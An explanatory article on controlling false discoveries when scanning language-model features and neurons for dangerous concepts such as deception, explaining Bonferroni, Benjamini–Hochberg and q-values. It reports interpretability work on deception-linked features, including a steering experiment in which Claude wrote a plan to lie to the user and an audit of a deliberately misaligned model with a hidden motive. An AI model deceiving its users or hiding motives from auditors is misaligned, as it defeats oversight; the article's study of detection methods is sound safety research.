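# Controlling false discoveries when scanning AI model components for dangerous concepts

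## What is a scan for dangerous concepts, and why does it produce false hits?

A scan for dangerous concepts searches the internal parts of a language model for those linked to a concept such as deception, social bias or making biological weapons. A component is any internal part that a scan tests, and a hit is a component that the scan reports as linked to the concept. Researchers run scans because a model's written answers show only part of its internal computation. If a component is reliably active during deception, researchers could monitor it to detect deception, or switch it off.

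Scans often test thousands or millions of components at once, so some score highly by luck, and most of the hits can be unrelated to the concept. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem, and geneticists faced it on a large scale long before anyone scanned a language model. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes how sequencing and imaging let scientists record thousands or millions of variables, which strained methods built for a few. Studies that searched the genome for markers of disease reported strong associations that follow-up studies failed to find, and uncorrected multiple testing was one widely accepted cause. Geneticists came to rely on replication and on methods that limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hits among all hits reported (counted as zero when no hits are reported). Interpretability researchers,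 who study the insides of neural networks, have begun to adopt these tools.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model recalculates the list, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed between the input and the output are called activations. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer, and its activation on a token is one number, which is large when the neuron is strongly active and near zero otherwise.

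Neurons are already part of the model, but they are hard to scan for a single concept because many are active on several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suggested that this happens because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts.

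A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing that mixture. It is a second, smaller network, which researchers train to rewrite the first model's activations as a sum of a few active features out of thousands. If x is the list of activations on one token, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i in activation space, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of that feature on that token. Each fᵢ(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, with negative results set to zero. Training rewards the SAE for a small squared error between x and its approximation, and penalises the total size of the feature activations. The penalty is what leaves most features at exactly zero on any given token. The full set of features from one trained SAE is its dictionary.

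The researcher chooses the size of a dictionary, limited only by budget. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, concentrating on one with 4,096. They took no position on whether a model is fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient description. A scan can involve testing hundreds of times as many features as there are neurons.

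### The steps of a scan

Take a dictionary of 32,768 features and a researcher who wants to know which of them go with deception. (The example is invented, but the dictionary is small beside the largest ones.)

1. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept: 500 transcripts in which a model deceives someone, and 500 in which it is honest.
2. The model processes all 1,000 transcripts, and the SAE gives each feature's activation on every token. The researcher reduces these to one number per feature per transcript, for instance the average over tokens or the peak.
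3. A program scores every feature by how much its numbers differ between the two groups. Common choices are a difference in averages, a correlation, or the accuracy with which the feature alone sorts the transcripts.
4. The program ranks the features by score, and the researcher draws a cutoff.
5. Someone labels the features above the cutoff, that is, gives each a short name such as "secrecy". The labeller, who may be a person or another language model, reads the passages on which the feature is most active.
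6. The researcher reports the hits, usually with their labels and a few striking passages.

Each step involves choices, and each option the researcher tries adds tests. A researcher who tries three ways of summarising the tokens at each of four layers, with a dictionary of the same size at each layer, runs twelve scans and produces 393,216 scores. A report that presents the best-looking scan and counts only its 32,768 tests understates how many the researcher ran.

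### The search of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known search for dangerous concepts followed this recipe only loosely. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features were dead, meaning that they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token.

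Because 12 million features are too many to read through, the team mainly wrote a prompt about the concept and looked at which features were most active on particular tokens. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included a feature for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. To narrow such lists, the researchers used sets of prompts, kept the features active on all of them, and often threw out any that were also active on "negative" prompts without the concept. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for example stories of AIs pretending to be good. They used something closer to a statistical scan only once, when they fitted a linear classifier to a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code and found a feature for unsafe code.

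The search turned up features for bias and slurs, sycophancy, secrecy, manipulation, "treacherous turns", scam emails and the development of biological weapons. The team then tested some of them by steering, which means adding a component's direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user when the team held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed activation.

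We cannot estimate how many of these hits were false, because the published search did not include a count of the features that could have qualified or a calculation of how many would have qualified by chance. A rough calculation suggests that pure chance was not the main risk. If the 300 features active on a token were a random draw from 12 million, two unrelated tokens would share fewer than 0.01 features on average, so requiring a feature to be active on several prompts would eliminate nearly all random matches. However, Templeton and colleagues found that the top features on a prompt often concerned syntax, punctuation or particular words. Those features recur across prompts for reasons unrelated to the concept, and negative prompts remove them only if the researcher has thought of the right contrast.

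Templeton and colleagues wrote that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying are different things, and that a model trained on many stories of betrayal should be expected to have features for betrayal. They did not think the existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought it was more informative to learn when the features become active, and said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. They also noted in the abstract that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether features faithfully capture the model's computations.

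An empty result needs as much caution as a hit, because a scan can only score the components it has. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion training tokens. Specialised hazardous knowledge may well be that rare.

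The statistical gap extended beyond Anthropic. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) lists the usual ways of validating a feature: reading the passages that activate it most strongly, scoring an automatic explanation of it, intervening on it, and correlating it with the presence of the concept. The paper argues that none of these methods limits the share of false discoveries among the reported features.

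### What laboratories scan with in 2026

Dictionaries are still used but no longer dominate. Most tools now rely on learned features, directions in activation space, or separate models that describe activations in words, according to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported using SAE features alongside newer methods in its alignment assessment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a move at Anthropic away from decomposing whole models and towards monitoring activations and tracing the causes of misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announces a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

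One describing model, from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), converts an activation into a passage of text. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, auditors who had this tool but no access to the model's training data found the model's hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the tool. But the descriptions can be wrong, and the tool generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every activation would take too much compute. Anthropic reads the output for recurring themes and looks for independent confirmation. The multiple testing problem remains when prose replaces a ranked list, because someone who reads thousands of fallible descriptions and picks out the alarming ones is still selecting from a large pool.

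Researchers have also returned to studying individual neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most neurons in one open model have a single main role, which a short description can capture. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests the related claim that only a small share of neurons matters on each token. Across 23 models, that share tended to fall as models grew, but the number of neurons needed rose, about twentyfold between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. Early results for safety work are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. Scanning neurons requires no dictionary, but it still means scoring a great many components.

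### Why most hits can be false

For each of the 32,768 features, the researcher starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the feature has no link to deception. Under this assumption, the feature's numbers differ between the two groups only because of which 1,000 transcripts the researcher happened to collect. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the null hypothesis is true and the test is sound, a feature's p-value will fall at or below the traditional cutoff of 0.05 one time in twenty.

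If each feature has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a false hit, a scan of 32,768 features will produce about 1,638 hits on average even when no feature is related to the dangerous concept. The chance of at least one false hit, called the family-wise error rate, is already 99.4% with only 100 independent tests and is close to 100% for the full scan. Correlation between features does not change the expected 1,638, but it can make the actual number vary widely from one set of transcripts to the next.

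Suppose now that 100 of the features really do go with deception. How many the scan finds depends on its power, the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. At a power of 80%, the expected results are these:

| | Linked to deception | Not linked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the cutoff | 80 | 1,633 | 1,713 |
| Fails the cutoff | 20 | 31,035 | 31,055 |
| All features | 100 | 32,668 | 32,768 |

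About 1,633 of the 1,713 hits, or 95%, are false, even though the test has a 5% error rate. That rate is the share of unlinked features that the test wrongly flags, not the share of hits that are false. A p-value of 0.05 therefore does not mean that a hit is 95% likely to be real, and in this scan only about 5% of hits are real.

Most of the hits are false mainly because real links are rare. If 5,000 features were linked to deception instead of 100, the same test at the same power would return 4,000 true hits and about 1,388 false ones, a false share of 26%. Features linked to dangerous concepts are presumably rare, though. Using more transcripts would increase the test's power, but this would not solve the problem. Even with perfect power, the scan would find all 100 real features and still return 1,633 false ones, so 94% of the hits would be false.

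Effect size measures how large a difference is, while the p-value reflects how strong the evidence is that the difference isn't zero. A common measure of effect size, d, divides the difference between the two group averages by the typical spread within a group. With n transcripts in each group, the usual test compares d × √(n/2) with a threshold of 1.96, so with 500 in each group a feature passes once its measured d reaches about 0.12. The 80% power in the example corresponds to a true d of about 0.18, which is small. A feature with that effect would score higher on a random deceptive transcript than on a random honest one only about 55% of the time, so even the 80 true hits might be poor at detecting deception.

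A stricter cutoff reduces false hits but misses more real features. At 0.001, the expected number of false hits drops from 1,633 to 33. But if all 100 real features have the modest effect just described, power also drops, to about 31%, so the researcher gets 31 true hits and 33 false ones, and misses 69 real features. Correction procedures such as false discovery rate control set the cutoff using a rule rather than the researcher's preference.

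### Four sources of false hits

The false hits counted so far arise from chance alone, and most would fail a second test. If the researcher collected 1,000 new transcripts and tested the 1,633 false hits again at the same cutoff, only about 82 would pass.

False hits also occur when the test is wrong about how a meaningless component would score, because the p-value depends on that comparison. Suppose the researcher has 1,000 independent transcripts of 400 tokens each and treats every token as a separate observation. The test then runs on 400,000 observations, but they are not independent, because tokens from the same transcript share a topic, a style and a speaker. As a result, the test gives very small p-values to ordinary differences between batches of transcripts, and far more than 5% of the unlinked features pass.

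Even a sound test can pick up a confound, something that accompanies the concept in the collected texts. If the deceptive transcripts came from role-play exercises and the honest ones from customer support, features for fiction, dramatic dialogue and perhaps long prompts would differ between the groups. These differences would be real and would reappear in every new batch from the same two sources, even though they had nothing to do with deception.

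Finally, the component may track a real concept but have the wrong label. The passages that most strongly activate the "treacherous turns" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet include ones about a company changing its terms after a takeover, a platform that fills up with advertisements once it is dominant, and a prosecutor going back on a promise. These passages do describe betrayal, but nothing in them indicates that the model was planning to betray anyone.

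False discovery rate control limits the share of hits that are due to chance, but it doesn't correct for confounds. Adding transcripts makes a confound look more convincing, because a larger sample shrinks the p-value of any real difference, whatever its cause.

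## How does false discovery rate control decide which hits to keep?

The simplest protection against chance hits is a stricter cutoff. Bonferroni's correction counts a feature as a hit only if its p-value is at or below α/m, where α is the error rate that a researcher will accept for the whole scan and m is the number of tests. Each unlinked feature then has a probability of at most α/m of becoming a false hit. The probability of at least one false hit, called the family-wise error rate, is no larger than the sum of these probabilities, which cannot exceed α. This limit holds however strongly the features are correlated.

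Holm's method, from 1979, gives the same guarantee and never keeps fewer hits. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The divisor can shrink because each rejected null hypothesis leaves one fewer that could produce the first false rejection. The smaller divisor makes little difference in a large scan. After 50 hits among 32,768 features, it has fallen only to 32,718.

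Geneticists apply the same arithmetic when they search the genome for variants associated with a disease. Their usual threshold is a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. The genome contains many more common variants than that, but people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so geneticists treat the search as roughly a million independent tests.

For the scan of 32,768 features, Bonferroni at 0.05 gives a cutoff of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. If 100 features are again linked to deception, each with a true d of about 0.18, Bonferroni would find about two of them. The researcher could be 95% sure of having no false hits, but would miss about 98 real ones.

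### Why genomics turned to a different error rate

Whether it is worth losing real hits to avoid any false ones depends on how much harm a false hit does. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, explain that early genome scans looked for the one or very few places linked to a trait, and a single false hit could waste a lot of work. In later experiments that measured the activity of thousands of genes at once, researchers expected many genes to differ and planned to check them afterwards. Guarding against any false hit in these experiments meant losing most of the findings.

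Some researchers were already working out the share of false hits by hand. In one yeast study that Storey and Tibshirani describe, a cutoff of 0.0085 produced 507 genes, with 53 expected by chance. A cutoff of 0.00016 produced 205, with one expected by chance. Three of the four studies they review used four or more cutoffs each, which made the results hard to interpret.

In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed controlling the expected share of hits that are false, which they called the false discovery rate (FDR). One of their examples was screening chemicals as potential drugs, where researchers want as many candidates as possible but too many false leads would burden the follow-up work. Scanning model components is similar when researchers plan to test every hit further, but less so when they will use a single hit to support a public claim that a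 model is deceptive.

When every null hypothesis is true, any hit is false, so the false share is either zero or one and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. When some links are real, the FDR is at most the family-wise error rate, so a method that controls only the FDR can use a looser cutoff. In simulations with 32 real effects of varying strength, Benjamini and Hochberg found that Bonferroni detected 42% of them and their own method detected 65%.

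How much power FDR control gains over Bonferroni depends on how many real effects there are to find. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2005), in *Power and type I error rate of false discovery rate approaches*, compared the two on 100 simulated genome-wide datasets and found that the FDR method had only slightly higher power. If a scan has only one detectable effect, an FDR method can loosen the cutoff only a little.

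### The Benjamini–Hochberg rule

The rule takes a target rate q and a list of m p-values. It has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank k at which the p-value is at or below k × q/m.
3. Report the features with the k smallest p-values as hits.

With ten features and a target of q = 0.10, the line that a p-value must meet rises by 0.01 at each rank.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg line | Meets it? | Holm line at α = 0.10 |
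|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.01 | yes | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.02 | yes | 0.0111 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | yes | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | no | 0.0143 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | yes | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.06 | no | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.07 | no | 0.0250 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.08 | no | 0.0333 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.09 | no | 0.0500 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | no | 0.1000 |

The largest rank with a p-value at or below its threshold is 5, so the rule keeps the first five features. This includes the fourth, even though its p-value of 0.043 is above its threshold of 0.04. At 0.10, Bonferroni has a fixed cutoff of 0.01 and keeps two features. Holm also keeps two, because the third feature's p-value is above its cutoff.

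Reading the rule as a search for a cutoff explains why it keeps the fourth feature. At a cutoff t, the researcher should expect at most m × t false hits, because each unlinked feature passes with probability t. If R(t) features pass, m × t/R(t) is a cautious estimate of the false share. At a cutoff of 0.043, four features pass and the estimate is 0.43/4, or about 11%. Raising the cutoff to 0.046 lets a fifth feature pass and lowers the estimate to 0.46/5, or about 9%. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their rule picks the cutoff that gives the most hits while keeping the estimated false share at or below q.

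An estimate made after looking at the data could still be biased, so the guarantee needs a separate argument. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) gives a short one for independent tests. Suppose all the p-values are fixed except that of one unlinked feature. The fixed p-values determine k, the total number of hits the scan would report if this feature were among them. The feature becomes a hit exactly when its p-value is at or below k × q/m, which happens with probability k × q/m. When it does, it is one of k hits and adds 1/k to the false share. Its average contribution is therefore (k × q/m) × (1/k) = q/m, whatever the value of k. Adding this up over the m₀ unlinked features gives an FDR of m₀ × q/m, which is never more than q.

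The argument requires valid p-values, meaning that the probability of an unlinked feature's p-value being at or below any cutoff t is at most t. It does not depend on how strong the real effects are.

Benjamini and Hochberg also applied the rule to a clinical trial of two treatments for heart attacks. The trial's report had claimed that one treatment reduced deaths in hospital, based on a p-value of 0.0095, without correcting for the 14 other outcomes in the same group. Bonferroni at 0.05 sets a cutoff of 0.05/15, or about 0.0033, which keeps three outcomes and drops the deaths result. That result has the fourth-smallest p-value, so its Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff is 4 × 0.05/15, or about 0.013, and the rule keeps it.

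Suppose the rule keeps 55 hits from the scan of 32,768 features at q = 0.10. The cutoff is then 55 × 0.10/32,768, or about 0.00017, which is about 300 times stricter than 0.05 and 110 times looser than Bonferroni's. On average, about five or six of the 55 hits would be false.

The cutoff adapts to the data, rising from about 0.000003 in a scan with one hit to about 0.015 in a scan with 5,000. Getting 55 hits from 100 linked features requires a true d of about 0.24. With a weaker d of 0.18, the rule would return only about nine hits, eight of them real. If the researcher then increased each group from 500 to 1,000 transcripts, the same weak effects would yield about 60 real hits at the same FDR.

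### When features are correlated

Features in a dictionary are not independent. Some are usually active together, and others split a concept, so that one is active where the other is not. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the rule still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher score on any unlinked feature must never make high scores on other features less likely. For one-sided tests on normally distributed scores, it is enough for each unlinked feature's score to have no negative correlation with any other feature's score.

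A scan can easily violate this condition, because features can be negatively correlated and researchers often use two-sided tests, which count a difference in either direction. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that the rule was safe for two-sided tests on normal scores, whatever the correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample and proof that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro produced in about 90 minutes. In the example, 96% of the tests are unlinked and share a hidden factor, while the real effects move against that factor. Some values of the factor push unlinked scores into the tails and also increase the number of hits, which loosens the cutoff when false hits are most likely. The FDR was above 1.04%, compared with a target of 1%.

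That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026) showed in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that some correlation patterns cause larger ones. At a target of 10%, they push the FDR to about 12.1% for two-sided tests and 15.2% for one-sided tests. The ratio of actual to target FDR also grows without limit, though slowly, as the target shrinks. Lei chose these patterns to make the rule fail, and a typical scan may do much better. Still, "FDR controlled at 10%" is an approximation for correlated features unless the positive-dependence condition holds.

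Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction works under any dependence between tests. It runs the same rule with q divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten tests this sum is about 2.9, and the corrected rule keeps two of the ten features in the table instead of five. For 32,768 tests the sum is about 11, so keeping 55 hits would require a p-value cutoff of about 0.000015. Benjamini and Yekutieli called the correction "very often unneeded" and too conservative. Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of features, and e-values, an alternative to p-values, can also handle dependence.

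The choice of rule makes a large difference to what a scan finds. These are approximate expected results for the running example, calculated as if the features were independent, with 500 transcripts in each group and 100 linked features:

| Rule | Real hits if d = 0.18 | False hits if d = 0.18 | Real hits if d = 0.24 | False hits if d = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 0.05 | 80 | 1,633 | 96 | 1,633 |
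| Bonferroni, 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 15 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 | 23 | 0.2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 0.10 | 8 | 1 | 50 | 5.5 |

When effects are weak, Benjamini–Yekutieli finds fewer hits than Bonferroni, although it controls a more lenient error rate. Its cutoff for the smallest p-value is 0.10/(32,768 × 11), which is stricter than Bonferroni's cutoff. It finds more hits than Bonferroni only when there are enough strong hits to loosen its cutoff.

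### A number for each feature

The Benjamini–Hochberg rule requires the researcher to choose q in advance and returns a yes or no for each feature. Storey and Tibshirani wanted a number for each feature that readers could compare with a threshold of their own. They called it the q-value, defined as the lowest FDR at which the scan would still include that feature. To estimate it, they first calculate, for every cutoff t at or above the feature's p-value,

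estimated FDR(t) = π₀ × m × t / R(t)

where π₀ is the estimated proportion of features with no link. The q-value is the smallest of these results. With π₀ set to 1, the first five features in the table have q-values of 0.008, 0.03, 0.07, 0.092 and 0.092. The fourth and fifth are equal because any list that includes the fourth can include the fifth and have a lower estimated FDR. All five are below 0.10, which matches the result of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule.

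Storey and Tibshirani estimate π₀, the share of features that are unlinked, from the large p-values. Unlinked features have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while linked ones cluster near 0. Nearly all the p-values above 0.5 therefore come from unlinked features, and doubling the share of p-values in that range gives an estimate of π₀. In data on 3,170 genes from two types of breast tumour, the estimate was 67%. At an FDR of 5%, the q-value method found 160 genes, while the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which in effect assumes that π₀ is 1, found 88. The original analysis had selected 9 to 11 genes using cutoffs chosen by hand.

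This refinement would barely help a scan for a rare concept. If 100 of 32,768 features are linked to the concept, π₀ is 99.7%, and the q-values barely differ from what Benjamini–Hochberg would give. The theory behind q-values also requires "weak dependence", meaning that correlations are local enough to stop mattering as the number of tests grows. Storey and Tibshirani argue that genes meet this condition because they work in small groups. Small clusters of related features might also meet it, but a factor that shifts thousands of features at once, such as transcript length, would violate it.

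A hit's q-value estimates the share of false hits among that hit and all the stronger ones, though readers often take it to be the probability that the hit itself is false. In Storey and Tibshirani's example, the gene MSH2 ranked eighth with a q-value of 0.013. About 1.3% of the genes with evidence at least that strong should be false hits, but the probability for MSH2 itself could be substantially higher, because the seven genes above it have stronger evidence and lower the average.

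The local false discovery rate is the probability that a particular feature is a false hit. To estimate it, a researcher looks only at p-values close to that feature's own. If unlinked features alone would produce one p-value in a narrow band and the scan has three there, about a third of the features in that band are unlinked. In the running example, about 10% of the 55 hits are false, but a hit right at the cutoff has about a 35% chance of being false. For a hit with a p-value of 10⁻⁸, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

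The local rate is more useful to someone about to spend weeks studying one feature. *MultipleTesting.com*, a guide to a correction tool for life scientists, recommends it for following up a single gene but warns that it is hard to estimate precisely. The estimate depends on how many p-values fall in a narrow band, and a scan may have only a handful in the region that matters.

### What the guarantee covers

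An FDR of 10% is an average over many hypothetical repeats of the scan with fresh transcripts, so more than 10% of the hits on any one list may be false. In the running example, the average is between five and six false hits out of 55, but even with independent features, about one scan in twenty would have ten or more. If no feature were linked to deception, the rule would return an empty list in 90% of scans and a list of only false hits in the other 10%.

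Correlation can make this much more extreme. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* describes an artificial case in which every null hypothesis is true and all the tests are identical, so all the p-values are equal. With q = 0.10, the scan reports no features 90% of the time and every feature the other 10%. The FDR is exactly 10%, but whenever the scan reports hits, all of them are false. Benjamini and Hochberg considered controlling the false share in each individual scan and called this the most desirable option, but they showed that it is impossible because a single hit makes the share 100% when all the null hypotheses are true.

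The guarantee also applies only to the complete list. If the researcher reads the labels of the 55 hits and publishes only the ten most alarming, all five or six false hits could be among them. The ten would still be about 10% false on average if alarming labels were equally common among true and false hits, but nothing ensures that they are. A safer way to get a shorter list than choosing by label is to raise the standard of evidence by lowering q and running the rule again. However, trying several values of q and reporting the most convenient one is another kind of selection.

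Discarding the obvious hits after the test is even riskier. Suppose 500 of the 32,768 features differ enormously between the two groups because the deceptive transcripts use a different format. The rule counts these features as true discoveries, since the difference is real, and including them loosens the cutoff for every other feature to about 0.0019. If another 100 features are linked to deception with a d of 0.24, the scan now returns about 637 hits: the 500 formatting features, 75 features linked to deception and 62 false hits. The FDR is 10%, as intended. But if the researcher then removes the formatting features as uninteresting, about 45% of the remaining hits are false. Researchers can avoid this by excluding such features before the test, using criteria that do not depend on the features' scores.

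### What counts as one family of tests

Every rule so far depends on m, and the researcher decides which tests count toward it. Statisticians call the set of tests corrected together a family. Benjamini and Yekutieli illustrate the choice with a 1979 study of children exposed to low levels of lead. The study compared 35 outcomes, which fell into three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores and language tests. Critics objected that it had corrected each group separately. With family-wise control at 0.05, separate correction keeps six outcomes and joint correction keeps only two. With FDR control at the same level, both approaches keep nine.

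This stability is one of the main attractions of FDR control. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that if researchers control the FDR at some level within each of several families, it is also controlled at that level across all the families combined, provided that each family is large and includes some real effects. Scans can fail the second condition. In the earlier example, a researcher runs twelve scans across four layers. If nothing is linked to deception at any layer and the scans are independent, each scan has a 10% chance of returning false hits, and the chance that at least one returns them is about 72%. Reporting only a scan that returned hits, with its FDR of 10%, would be badly misleading.

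A sensible family therefore includes every score the researcher could have chosen to report, here all 393,216. But when layers are pooled, one full of strong but uninteresting hits can loosen the cutoff for the others. Whether or not the layers are pooled, the researcher has to define the family before seeing the scores.

### Two applications to model components

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) used Bonferroni correction in a search for neurons that respond to only one concept. The model studied, TabPFN, makes predictions from tables of data and is not a language model. Knauer and Rodner gave it records from a hospital emergency department, used diagnostic codes as the concepts, and scored every pair of neuron and code across 12 layers of 192 neurons. Surprisal measured how high the neuron ranked among all neurons for that code, and selectivity measured how much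 it favoured that code over the others. In each of four prediction tasks, they took the pair with the best combination of scores and multiplied the smaller of its p-values by twice the number of pairs, because each pair had two tests.

The best pair was significant in two of the four tasks, with corrected p-values of 0.000002 and 0.006. In the other two tasks, the values were 0.89 and 1.00, even though one of those neurons had the highest possible surprisal. Surprisal could never be significant after the correction. Its p-value is the neuron's rank divided by the number of neurons, so it is at least 1/2,304, and the correction multiplies it by twice the number of pairs, which always takes it above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decided the outcome.

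They also acknowledge a problem that Bonferroni cannot fix. The correction works under any dependence between tests, but it needs valid p-values, and theirs assume that scores are independent across neurons and codes. Scores are likely to be dependent for neurons in the same layer and codes in the same hierarchy, so the two significant results are less secure than their p-values imply.

Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, applied multiple testing to SAE features to study people's survey answers rather than the model. In one experiment, participants saw a tweet opposing cuts to police funding and explained in their own words why its author might hold that view. Some participants saw wording that gave the author "social cover", in the form of an article that could justify the opinion. Carlson ran the 1,033 answers through Google's small open model Gemma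 2 2B, recorded which of 12,005 features were active anywhere in each answer, and looked for features that appeared more often under one version of the tweet.

Carlson's method limits the probability of k or more false hits, where the researcher chooses k. It estimates the cutoff by randomly reweighting the answers thousands of times and recording how large the k-th highest score becomes by chance. Every feature receives the same weights, so the simulated scores keep the correlations of the real ones. Carlson did not use the Benjamini–Hochberg rule because the features depend on one another in complicated ways that may not meet its conditions, and considered protection against the worst possible dependence too conservative.

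With k = 1, which is ordinary family-wise control, the scan found two features, both related to articles. With k = 5, it found 11, with less than a 5% chance that five or more were false. Unlike an FDR guarantee, this limits the number of errors in a single list with 95% probability. The limit is loose, because four of the 11 hits (36%) could still be false. A rough calculation from Carlson's published test statistics suggests that Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 0.10 would keep at least eight of the 11. Carlson's theory works only for small k, so it can't yet limit the false share of a long list.

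Some of the 11 hits appear to overlap, judging by their labels. Several respond to mentions of an article, and two respond to articles linking cuts in police funding with crime. Counting them as 11 separate findings therefore overstates how much the scan found. A scan for deception that returned several near-copies of one feature would have the same problem.

A second experiment shows how much depends on the null hypothesis. Carlson tested 3,915 features on 503 answers about the causes of inflation, after removing the half of the dictionary most often active in general text and any features that were never active in the answers. The null hypothesis for each feature was that it never appears in such answers, and the scan rejected this hypothesis for 818 features. But a single answer in which a feature is active disproves the hypothesis, so all 3,915 null hypotheses were already false and no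 correction was needed to avoid false hits. Carlson's estimates of how often each feature appears are more informative. Features for uncertainty or hedging, for example, appeared in between 21% and 36% of answers.

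## What should a component's score be compared with?

Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and the q-value all start from a list of p-values, and none of them corrects p-values that were calculated wrongly. To calculate the p-values, the researcher has to know how features unlinked to the concept score. Textbook formulas assume that transcripts are independent and that average scores follow a bell curve. A researcher can also build the comparison directly, for example by shuffling the labels on the transcripts or by running the same scan on a network with random weights. These comparisons test different null hypotheses, so a feature may pass one and fail another.

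### A dead salmon and an untrained network

The best-known demonstration of false positives from uncorrected testing is a brain scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned the fish while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. They tested each voxel, a small block of the image, for higher activity during the photographs than during rest. At a cutoff of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance, and false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring voxels are correlated. When the team controlled the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxels passed, even when the permitted rate was 25%.

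Uncorrected results were common at the time. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not made the correction either.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence, found the main directions along which those averages varied at each layer, and correlated each direction with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05 before correction. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance.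 The individual correlations are weak, and the researchers expect Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction to remove them, just as correction removed the apparent brain activity in the salmon.

### Cases that correction does not fix

Some effects are large compared with guessing but not compared with an untrained network. The same researchers trained probes on 1,000 film-review sentences and found that every layer of the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. When they trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. A stricter correction would not have changed the first result, because the probes could detect sentiment. Probes probably work on the random copies because even a random network gives similar activations to similar words, so a probe can detect words like "awful" without the network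 having learned anything about them.

The real model's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so this result doesn't show that training added nothing. In a second test, on parts of speech, only the middle layers of the real model beat the random copies. The researchers warn that the other layers still contain grammatical information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and it remains after passing through random layers.

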